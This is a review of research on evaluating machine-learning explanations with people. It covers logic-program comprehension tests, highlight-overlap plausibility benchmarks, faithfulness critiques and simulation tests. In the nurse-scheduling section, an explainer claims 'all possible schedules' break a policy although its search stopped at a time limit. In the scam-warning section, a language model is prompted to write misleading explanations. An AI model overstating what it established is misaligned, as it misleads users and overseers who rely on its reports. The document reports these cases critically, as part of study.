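In the first of two experiments, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück read short programs that defined four family relations. All had taken a course in Prolog, the language the rules were written in, so they were not lay participants in the usual sense. Each relation was called only "p". The students looked at a family tree and answered seven questions per relation, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob.

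Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues focused on invented concepts, which a learning system adds by itself to shorten its rules. For example, a helper concept for "parent" reduces the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three. Every student saw two programs with this helper, labelled "p1", and two without it. Some students saw familiar words such as "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw codes such as "q1" and "q2".

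The helper concept did not make programs easier in general. The best evidence that it helped came from the great-grandparent program with coded names, where the effect was only marginal (p = 0.09). This is consistent with the alien experiments, in which newly defined concepts slowed readers down. Familiar words raised average scores for all four relations, but the difference was clearly significant only for "grandfather".

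The students also had to suggest a meaningful name for each relation. Those who found the right one scored much higher.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score out of 7, correct name | Mean score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

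Students who had to think of a name before answering did no better than those who named the relation afterwards, so a good name may not make a concept easier to use. The students who understood the program may have been better at both naming the relation and answering the questions. The researchers never gave the helper concept a meaningful label, so it is still unknown whether people would benefit if a system called a concept it invented "parent" instead of "p1".

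The procedure also departed from the definition by showing students the program again with the first question and by including the time they spent answering in the recorded study time. Students who took less time tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.38), which suggests that the slower students were having difficulty rather than taking more care.

### An invented chemistry

The other experiment tested Michie's criterion directly, with 43 Osnabrück students. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem so that nobody could recognise it. A system called Metagol learned four rules from a few positive and negative examples. One group of 22 students got the same examples and tried to work out the rules themselves. Thirteen of them wrote down an answer, and one answer was correct.

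Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After reading Metagol's rules, the same students averaged 5.24. The other 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33. They answered 62% of the questions correctly, against 25% for the first group before it read the rules, a difference of 37 percentage points. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

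The gain is probably real but somewhat inflated. The test had the same form as the family questions, with five true-or-false items and two with four possible answers, each with a "don't know" option. Someone who guessed every time would score 3 on average, so the students without rules must often have ticked "don't know". If they had guessed instead, the gap between the two groups would have been about 1.3 points rather than 2.6. The students had also all studied logic and Prolog. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues were already running a plain-language version with people who lacked that background when they published these results.

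### When explanations make people worse

A person can also do worse after an explanation than without one. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect as

E = C(with explanation) − C(self-learning)

and call an explanation beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if it is below.

The researchers' machine had learned to win at noughts and crosses. Three early trials with that game, on university students, German schoolchildren and Mechanical Turk workers, showed no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed. The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

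Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. In training, everyone learned which move was correct, but only one group also saw an explanation in words and pictures. Of the 90 Mechanical Turk workers, the main analysis covers the 58 with middling initial scores, split evenly between the groups.

| Position | What the learned strategy tells the player | Result with explanations |
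|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Take the winning territory | No better than self-learning |
| Win in two moves | Make two threats at once while the opponent has none | Better than self-learning (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one threat, which the opponent must block, and keep a two-move win in reserve | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window", which consists of two conditions. Explanations do harm when the strategy is too complex to learn. The researchers picture a learner as searching through possible programs, whose number they estimate as

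mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

for programs of n rules, where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of basic concepts and j the most conditions a rule can have. For the Island Game, m is 4 and p and j are both 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number by 32. The Mechanical Turk workers seemed able to take in two rules, or about a thousand possible programs. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules, or about 34 billion. People who pick up only part of such a strategy may play worse than if they had relied on their own judgment.

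The other condition for an explanation to help is that applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem from the bare rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure this work by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of at each step. A board counts as 10 (one for the board and one for each square), and working out a single legal move comes to 34. Counting threats saves work in a two-move win, because the player no longer has to imagine every reply, but it saves none in a one-move win.

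This theory fits the data well, but it has not been tested rigorously. The limit of two rules came from strategies that participants in the same experiment wrote down afterwards, and there were only three types of position to explain. A sample of German students was too small to help, with two people in one group and seven in the other. Ai and colleagues call the results preliminary. The harm is the more important finding, because a study that only asked people whether they liked the explanations could have missed it.

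### Looser uses of the word

Other researchers have used "comprehensible" to mean whatever people find easy to read. Much of this work compares rule sets with decision trees, which test one condition at a time, and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes. In a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, people ranked models by how understandable they seemed and placed trees above rules. Also in 2011, Huysmans and colleagues gave people problems to solve with each format. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, and they also preferred them.

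Huysmans and colleagues measured performance, as Muggleton and Schmid later did. But comparing formats alone cannot show whether even the best one teaches people more than they would learn from the data. Freitas stresses the importance of comprehensibility in a 2014 position paper on classifiers, but Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues object that the paper offers no definitive test for it.

A recent survey asked people only for their opinions. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program that explains a hospital's nurse schedule. If a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off, the program tries to make a schedule in which she works that day, then reports which policies that schedule would break. Here the answer is that Zelda prefers her days off to start on a Saturday. Twelve people read this explanation and one about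 another nurse, and answered the question "Does this explanation make sense?"

Nine of the twelve said yes to each explanation. Most of the others said yes after rereading, and only one person said no, in Zelda's case. At least ten rated their understanding 4 or 5 out of 5 for each explanation, though three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's.

Participants did not have to use the explanations for anything. In a test in Michie's spirit, researchers could ask people who had seen an explanation whether Zelda will work on the first Saturday in March, and ask the same question of people who had seen only her February calendar. The second group would probably also get it right, because the calendar shows her off every weekend. In that case, the explanation would have no measurable effect, even though it made perfect sense.

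The gap is bigger in Howard's case. He had made no particular request, and the question was why he did not have the day shift on 8 February. According to the explanation, "all possible schedules" with Howard on that shift would violate a policy. The program had not established this, because it could not finish its search. It stopped after a time limit and used the latest schedule it had found, in which a nurse called Yanni lost her preferred shift. A note at the end mentions that other schedules might break different policies, but not that one might break none. All twelve participants said the explanation made sense, immediately or on rereading. They could not have known that its main claim might be false, and the survey question gave them no reason to consider this.

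### How researchers use the measure now

Later experiments keep the comparison with self-learning but apply it to harder skills. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends the comparison to the order in which people learn concepts. In a trial on an efficient sorting method, teaching simple concepts before complex ones improved comprehension.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people how to find faults in electrical circuits. The best first test splits the possible fault locations in half. With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from the other four yields one bit of information, while one that separates a single location from the other seven yields about 0.54. Participants earned points according to how informative their choice was, rather than just being marked right or wrong. They also had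 to apply the strategy to finding blockages in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

Earlier experiments in this line used explanations from templates that experts wrote for each task. In this one, language models turned the learned program into prose, and researchers checked the best candidates for errors. Of the 144 Prolific participants in the analysis, 40 learned by themselves, 62 read the machine-written explanations and 42 read short ones written by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems.

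The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. In this group, the expert's explanations worked clearly better on circuits than either self-learning or the machine-written text. This analysis was exploratory and sorted people by a single answer, so another experiment is needed to confirm the result. Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long for the problem, which would fit the cognitive window.

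They had also asked three language models to rate explanations. For game playing and sorting, the models rated the new machine-written prose higher than the old templates, even though the templates had helped people learn in earlier trials. High ratings were therefore a poor guide to how well an explanation teaches, as they can be when people do the rating. The models that wrote the prose, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, and current ones might do better.

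*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes Michie's criterion as a central goal for AI systems that do research. On this view, such a system has explained a discovery only when people can apply the discovery correctly to new cases. The comparison group would be harder to arrange than in Osnabrück. Students there tried for only minutes to find the rule and failed, whereas scientists given only the raw data behind a real discovery might work on it for years.

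## Whether an explanation looks right: comparing highlighted words with human highlights

The logic program experiments measured what people could do after reading an explanation. Researchers in language processing often ask a simpler question: does the explanation match the one a person would have given? They have people mark the words that justify a label, or the part of a photograph that shows the object, and score a model's feature attribution by how much it overlaps with those marks. They usually call the result plausibility. People only supply the marks and never see the explanation being tested.

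### Collecting the marks

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) compares two ways of involving people in evaluation. In the first, reviewers choose between existing explanations or correct them, but seeing the explanations may bias them, and their judgments apply only to those explanations. In the second, people see only an input and its label, and mark the parts of the input that are important. Researchers can store these marks and compare any number of later explanations with them, without recruiting anyone again.

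Mohseni and Ragan collected marks of this kind for a "human-grounded" benchmark. Ten people with no special knowledge of the subjects looked at 100 photographs on a tablet and outlined the area that mattered most for recognising the object. For texts, the benchmark relied on experts instead of lay people, with two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighting words in newsgroup posts about electronics and medicine.

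They then tested LIME on an image classifier from Google. LIME's precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.58. Roughly speaking, 39% of what it highlighted lay inside the area people had marked, and it covered 58% of that area. In a photograph of a cat, two of the highlighted patches had nothing to do with the cat. Mohseni and Ragan treat this as an error by LIME, but LIME may have shown correctly that the classifier relied on the background. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) mentions evidence that models answering questions about images do not seem to focus on the same parts of an image as people do.

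The later version of the benchmark, which Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) describe in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, has 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Ten Mechanical Turk workers, paid about $10 an hour, marked each one. The researchers gave each pixel or word a weight that rises with the number of workers who marked it, rather than settling disagreements by vote. An animal's face, which many workers selected, therefore counts for more than its back.

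Much of the work on text follows *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that combines seven existing datasets, about 745,000 items in total. The tasks include labelling film reviews, checking factual claims against source texts and reading reports of clinical trials. In each dataset, people had marked passages that support the answer, but often only enough to justify it. An attribution method can then lose points for highlighting good evidence that the annotator didn't mark. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the test documents.

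| Documents | Annotators | Number of documents | Annotators per document | Average time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 200 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| Wikipedia passages with yes-or-no questions | Mechanical Turk workers | 199 | 3 | 21 minutes |
| Clinical trial reports | Medical professionals | 125 | 1 | 31 minutes |

The amount of text annotators marked depended heavily on their instructions. In 50 reviews that they marked exhaustively, the marks covered 19% of the text, compared with 7% to 9% under the original instructions.

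DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 for the yes-or-no questions to 0.85 for the factual claims. For some datasets, including the yes-or-no questions, they compared each annotator with the majority vote on each word. This makes agreement look somewhat higher than it is, because each annotator's own vote is part of the majority. Only one person marked each clinical report, so there is no agreement figure for those, and although they expected medical professionals to agree, they did not check.

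### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a person justifies a positive label for "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" by marking "year's", "best", "most" and "unpredictable". An attribution method highlights "best", "most", "unpredictable" and "comedy". Three of the four words in each set match.

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the method's words that the person also marked, with recall, the share of the person's words that the method found. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Both are 3/4 here, so

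F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.75

Intersection over union divides the number of shared words by the number that either side marked:

IOU = 3 / 5 = 0.6

DeYoung and colleagues apply this measure to passages. They count a highlighted passage as a match if its overlap with a human highlight exceeds 0.5, then compute an F1 score from the matches. An overlap of 0.6 therefore earns the same credit as a perfect overlap.

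Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so any cut-off is arbitrary. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, doesn't require one. The researcher goes down the list of words from the highest score, calculates precision and recall at each word, plots one against the other and measures the area under the curve. Say the order is "comedy", "best", "unpredictable", "most", "year's", "and", "the". The words the person highlighted are in places two to five, where precision is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. A common way to compute the area is to average these numbers, which gives 0.68. If "comedy" were fifth instead of first, the score would be 1, the maximum.

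AUPRC depends heavily on how much of the text people marked. When DeYoung and colleagues ranked words at random, the score was 0.26 on film reviews but 0.59 on a set of short commonsense questions. LIME scored 0.54 on the same questions. So a score of 0.5 might be good on one dataset but worse than chance on another.

The choice of measure can also change which model's highlights count as more plausible. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained classifiers on hateful and ordinary posts, each marked by three people. One version learned from the words a majority had marked, and another from the words any annotator had marked. On the passage-matching measure, the majority version scored 0.14 and the other scored 0.50. On AUPRC, the majority version scored 0.75 and the other scored 0.24.

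Annotators of those posts agreed only moderately about which words mattered (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Muscato and colleagues object that a majority vote hides such differences, though people may reasonably disagree about what is offensive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also criticizes scoring against a single reference explanation when several may be valid. It adds that plausibility depends on who is judging, since technical vocabulary may convince a lay person even when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is wrong.

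### Why a good match says little about the model

The main objection, made in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is that an explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. More careful annotation would not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program trained on human-written explanations to explain a classifier's decisions. Its text will sound human, but it may not describe how the classifier reached its decision. A judge who reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take it for the model's reasoning.

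They argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot provide the correct highlights for testing faithfulness. When annotators mark words, they record what they think a model should rely on.

The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. In a later test, a classifier misclassified the film review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". If "masterpiece" caused the error, a faithful explanation would highlight that word. But a person justifying the correct, negative label would mark "how not to", so the faithful explanation would score zero. Jacovi and Goldberg want a method to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, so they reject comparison with human highlights as a test of faithfulness.

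A faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong. Suppose people highlight the words of praise in a film review, and one classifier relies on those words while another relies only on "comedy". A faithful attribution method highlights the praise for the first classifier and gets an F1 of 1, but it highlights "comedy" for the second and gets 0. A useless method that highlights praise whatever the classifier does gets 1 both times, so it scores higher overall even though it hides the second classifier's fault. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the problem to the use of prior knowledge that is independent of the model.

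A simple way to expose the useless method is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers. If the highlights stay the same, they do not depend on what the classifier learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits this test to Adebayo and colleagues (2018).

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same objection to experiments in which people do a task with a model's help. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The explanations are useful, but everything they convey about the model's reasoning is false. Jacovi and Goldberg view forward simulation more favorably, listing it among the ways researchers test whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model.

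DeYoung and colleagues' results show how far the two qualities can diverge. Besides AUPRC, they measured comprehensiveness, the average drop in the model's confidence when they deleted the words an attribution method ranked highest. A large drop suggests that the model relied on those words. The table gives the results for film reviews. Attention weights are values inside the network that control how it combines words, and gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word.

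| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Drop in confidence (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

If the random scores are left out, the ranking by agreement is the exact reverse of the ranking by confidence drop. Attention weights agreed with people best in five of the seven datasets, but produced the smallest confidence drop of the three methods in all seven. LIME came first on both measures for the factual claims and for a set of sentence pairs, so the reversal does not hold in every dataset.

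Comprehensiveness is an imperfect measure too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Still, these measures all test the model, whereas an overlap score can be computed without running the model again and would be the same for any model that produced the same highlights.

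### What agreement with people can show

Overlap scores are more informative when a researcher has other grounds to think that an explanation is faithful. A high score then means that the model relies on evidence people would accept, and a low score is a reason to examine the model. Mohseni and colleagues say that they assume faithfulness and do not test it.

Some models are built to make this assumption reasonable. One part selects a passage, and a separate part predicts the label from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the passage as faithful by construction and report only how well it agrees with people's highlights. For one such model, this agreement was a token F1 of 0.81 for factual claims but only 0.15 for film reviews. The model still labelled the reviews well (F1 of 0.86), so it had apparently found evidence that people did not mark. Part of the mismatch is an artefact,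 because the model could select only whole sentences and people had marked phrases. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers have to verify any claim that a model is faithful by design.

Plausibility may also be useful as a measure of how well an explanation communicates. Pinto and Paquette consider it a precondition of understanding, and *Unifying VXAI* notes that explanations that match people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found that end users cared more about explanations they could follow in practice than about technical accuracy, and never asked how the algorithm worked. One expert in the same research warned that a false explanation could be more deadly in medicine. Users' requests are weak evidence here, since people rarely ask for protection against an error they cannot see.

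Overlap is only a rough guide even to what people find convincing. Mohseni and colleagues had 200 Mechanical Turk workers rate heatmaps for photographs of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The correlation between the ratings and overlap with the stored human marks was 0.43. It fell to 0.27 when the researchers instead used a plain outline of the animal, so the marks do capture something about people's judgment. But no heatmap got a rating below 3, even where the overlap was very poor. Raters also criticized heatmaps more for missing part of the animal than for including background, though highlighted background may be the better clue that a classifier has learned something irrelevant.

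According to *Unifying VXAI*, some authors use "comprehensibility" to mean a close match between an explanation and human reasons. This has little in common with the comprehensibility that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues measured, because nobody has to read or apply the explanation to measure the match.

### Scoring without people

Once human highlights have been stored, testing plausibility only requires a calculation, so in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms it is closer to functionally-grounded than to human-grounded evaluation. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that scores eight attribution methods this way. It uses stored highlights for film reviews, hateful posts and sentence pairs, and measures token F1, passage matching and AUPRC.

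In Dhaini and colleagues' demonstration on film reviews, SHAP came first on all three measures. Its lead was small, with a token F1 of 0.316 against 0.293 to 0.297 for the other seven methods. It did not come first on any of the toolkit's four measures of faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues advise users to choose a method by the property that matters most to them. Their study with 20 people tested whether the software was easy to use, not whether the explanations helped anyone.

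Some researchers use a language model instead of people to mark the important words. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this for datasets that lack human highlights. On 30 hand-marked examples from one of these datasets, which contains short texts labelled by sentiment, the language model's marks reached an F1 of 0.66. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses language models as the reference, partly because human marks often reflect people's prior beliefs rather than how the explained model works. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about human marks, but switching to another language model does not solve the problem, because its marks are also an outside opinion about what the explained model should have used.

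*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) supplements token F1 with a small task for people. They see the words or image regions that a classifier selected from a disaster-related post and have to work out the post's category. This at least tests whether the selection conveys anything to a reader. Overlap scores are hard to apply to prose explanations because, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* observes, these have no correct highlights to compare with.

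### Scam warnings that cite the right words

A prose explanation can mention the right words and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested how readers respond to such explanations. They trained a classifier to detect scam messages, used a variant of SHAP to find the words that influenced it most, and had GPT-5.2 write explanations that cited those words.

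One message claimed that a bank had suspended the reader's account and demanded an immediate update of account details. The sound explanation identified the suspension and the urgency as common phishing tactics. The misleading explanation also cited the suspension, along with the request for an update, but described both as routine fraud prevention. A score based on matching words would differ little between the two explanations.

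Twenty-eight adults, recruited through university mailing lists and online, each rated nine explanations on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for explanations that cited the classifier's evidence but were not written in any special style.

| Quality | Sound explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Clarity | 4.27 | 3.50 |
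| Grounding in the message's evidence | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| Appropriateness | 4.14 | 3.22 |
| Support for the reasoning | 3.92 | 3.14 |

Readers found the misleading explanations much less helpful, so they noticed that something was wrong, but their ratings for grounding barely fell. That fall was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. An and colleagues call this result a "grounding illusion". The term is a little unfair to the readers, who were asked only whether the explanation referred to specific cues in the message, which the misleading ones did. The result is better evidence that the scale is flawed than that readers were fooled, since a researcher who used the scale to check explanations would accept many misleading ones.

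Another comparison is more directly relevant to Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that people cannot judge faithfulness. An and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write sound explanations without access to the classifier's evidence. Readers rated these 3.96 for grounding, about the same as the 3.89 for explanations that used the evidence, so the ratings did not show which explanations drew on what had influenced the classifier.

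Two language models that rated the same kinds of explanation distinguished helpfulness from grounding more sharply. GPT-5.4 gave the misleading explanations 1.0 for helpfulness and 3.4 for grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 1.5 and 4.5.

The experiment cannot show how many people a misleading explanation would fool, because participants never had to decide whether to trust a message. The scoring guide also defines helpfulness as helping the user understand "why the message is risky", which reveals that the message is risky. Someone who receives the message without that hint may be easier to reassure.

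## Predicting a classifier before and after seeing explanations: text and tables

The readers of the scam warnings only rated the explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead used simulation tests, in which people predict a model's output, to evaluate five kinds of explanation. Two kinds clearly improved people's predictions, one on tables and the other on edited inputs.

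### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, began with an easier task than prediction. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from the original posts, which contained giveaways such as header lines and the names of frequent authors, and the second from posts with many of these giveaways removed by hand. On further posts from the same newsgroups, the first classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On web pages about religion, where the giveaways were useless, the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

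Mechanical Turk workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with six words per explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. A hundred workers took each version of the test. They were good at finding the better classifier in every version, and did best with LIME when an algorithm picked posts that covered many important words. In another task, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes in total and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

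These tasks suit lay people because anyone who knows a little about religion can see that an author's name is a poor reason to call a post atheist. But a worker can reject a classifier because its reasons look silly and still be unable to predict its next output. Every version of the choice test also included explanations, from LIME or a simpler method, so it is unclear how well workers would have chosen from the posts alone.

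### The five methods and the two tests

Hase and Bansal used two neural networks. One labelled single sentences from film reviews positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. Each participant worked with one dataset and one of these methods:

- LIME lists the five features that counted most for one input, with their weights.
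- Anchor gives a rule, for example a word whose presence makes it very likely that the classifier will output the same label again.
- Prototype is a classifier in its own right, which gives an input the label of the most similar example in its memory and shows that example.
- Decision Boundary finds an edited input that gets the opposite label and lists the edits one at a time, with the classifier's score after each.
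- Composite combines the other four.

One LIME explanation was for a review that called a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". It started from a baseline of 0.54, added 0.15 for "look" and 0.10 for "best", and subtracted 0.08 for "teenagers", 0.12 for "they" and 0.18 for "cynical". The total was 0.41, below one half, so the classifier labelled the review negative, but the correct label was positive.

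The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the classifier's output, but no explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They put these away too and predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

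The result is the change in accuracy from the second phase to the fourth. If someone gets 20 of 32 right before the explanations and 22 after, the change is about 6 percentage points.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw an input, its correct label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. In the second, they answered the same questions with an explanation of the original output. One review, which the classifier classified as positive, was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". An algorithm changed this to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's explanation gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. The edited review kept both positive words, so the output would probably stay positive, and it did. With LIME or Prototype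 explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

### What goes wrong without the four controls

Hase and Bansal combined four precautions that, according to them, no earlier simulation test had combined.

They never asked participants to predict the output that an explanation described. If they had asked for the label of the review about teenage boys while showing its LIME explanation, anyone could have read "negative" off the total of 0.41. Three earlier studies did use the same items for explanation and prediction. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had online workers guess a text classifier's output from highlighted words. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) tested a system that answers questions about images, and found no benefit from explanations even though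 the items were the same. For tests that cannot use separate items, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They sort explanations by whether the output can be guessed from the explanation alone, measure the gain in each group and average the groups equally, so that explanations that reveal the output cannot dominate the result, even if there are many of them.

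The second precaution was to measure accuracy before anyone saw an explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants already averaged 71% on the income data after seeing examples without explanations. Without that baseline, a score of 70% after reading explanations could look like a 20-point gain over guessing, which would give 50%, even if the explanations had taught participants nothing.

The researchers also balanced the test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who always recognised the reviewer's opinion would match this classifier on 81% of ordinary film reviews without knowing anything about it, but on only half of the balanced items. Likewise, half the edits in the counterfactual test changed the output, so always answering "no change" would score no better than chance. The drawback is that this mix of cases is unusual, since a real user of the film classifier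 would see a mistake in about one in five reviews.

Finally, Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every question, because an earlier test of Anchor had let people skip. Skipping can make a rule that covers very few cases look perfect. For example, a rule might cover only reviews containing "comedy", which it labels positive, and only three of 20 test reviews might contain that word. Participants who may skip the other 17 can score three out of three, whereas those who must answer all 20 would score about 58%, because they would be guessing on the other 17 and get about half of them right.

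### What the explanations changed

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for text and tables combine both kinds of test, and the last two columns combine both datasets, so every answer appears in two columns. An asterisk marks a result with p below 0.05.

| | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
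| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25* | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

LIME helped people predict the classifier on tables (p = 0.014), and Prototype helped them predict the effect of edits (p = 0.032). Nothing else showed a clear gain. Combining four explanations did not clearly help either, perhaps because participants had more to read and remember.

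Both positive results are fragile. The 95% interval for LIME on tables runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for Prototype runs from 1 to 18. The table contains 20 comparisons, so one would be expected to have p below 0.05 by chance even if no explanation had any effect. A standard correction for 20 comparisons requires p below 0.0025, which neither result meets. LIME's result would not meet even the 0.01 threshold needed to correct for just the five methods in its column.

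The failures are no more certain. LIME's interval for text runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the true effect could be a gain as large as the one on tables. Hase and Bansal collected 39 complete or partial tests across ten combinations of method and dataset, an average of about four per combination. The tests produced more than 2,100 answers, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other, and three or four people are very few for estimating how much people differ.

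The design also lacks a control group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the examples again or answered the same questions a second time. This probably mattered little in forward simulation, because the five changes average close to zero. In the counterfactual test, all five groups improved, by 6 points on average. Some of that improvement could come from thinking about the same question again, in which case Prototype contributed less than 9.53 points.

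Prototype also differs from the other methods in being a separate classifier, so the people in that group were apparently predicting a slightly different model from everyone else. Its success may show that this kind of model is easier to predict, rather than that its explanations would help people predict an existing network.

One failure shows what the explanations left out. The classifier gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". It gave a negative label to the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and only 7 of 13 answers predicted this after people saw the explanations. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive label likely, which doesn't help when the word has been removed. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, so nothing suggested that changing three of them would matter. Both explanations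 described what was enough to produce the original label, but to predict the new one, people needed to know what was necessary for the original. No reviewer would write the edited sentence, so ordinary reading is also a poor guide to its label.

### Ratings and predictions

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for both text (4.78) and tables (5.36). Composite came second in both, although it did not clearly improve participants' predictions in either.

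To see whether ratings could replace the test, Hase and Bansal checked whether people predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated higher. They found no evidence that they did. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables.

Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this does not show ratings are useless. The data do not rule out a gain of 5 points for each step up the scale, which would make a difference of around 30 points between a rating of 1 and a rating of 7. For tables, the method with the highest ratings was also the best method. But ratings would have been a bad guide to Prototype, which had the lowest average rating on tables and the largest gain in the counterfactual test.

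### Tests without experts

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal required this because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. They paid participants $15 an hour, ran the sessions in person and gave a screening test. Two people failed the test and a third finished suspiciously fast, which left 29. Ten of them came back for a second dataset and method.

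These students were lay people in one sense, since they were not experts on films or incomes. But they had some knowledge of the notation, as did the students who read logic programs in Osnabrück. Ribeiro and colleagues also switched groups when their task became more technical. To test whether people notice that a classifier has learned a misleading pattern, they replaced Mechanical Turk workers with graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning.

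Some of these results are therefore more likely than others to hold for lay people. Where explanations did little for students who could read a table of weights, there is little reason to expect them to do more for people who cannot. LIME's gain on tables may not hold for lay people at all. This matters for application-grounded evaluation too, because the intended user of an explanation may know the subject well but have no training in statistics. A loan officer, for example, knows far more about income than these students, but may know less about what a weight of −0.18 means.

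### Letting people experiment with the classifier

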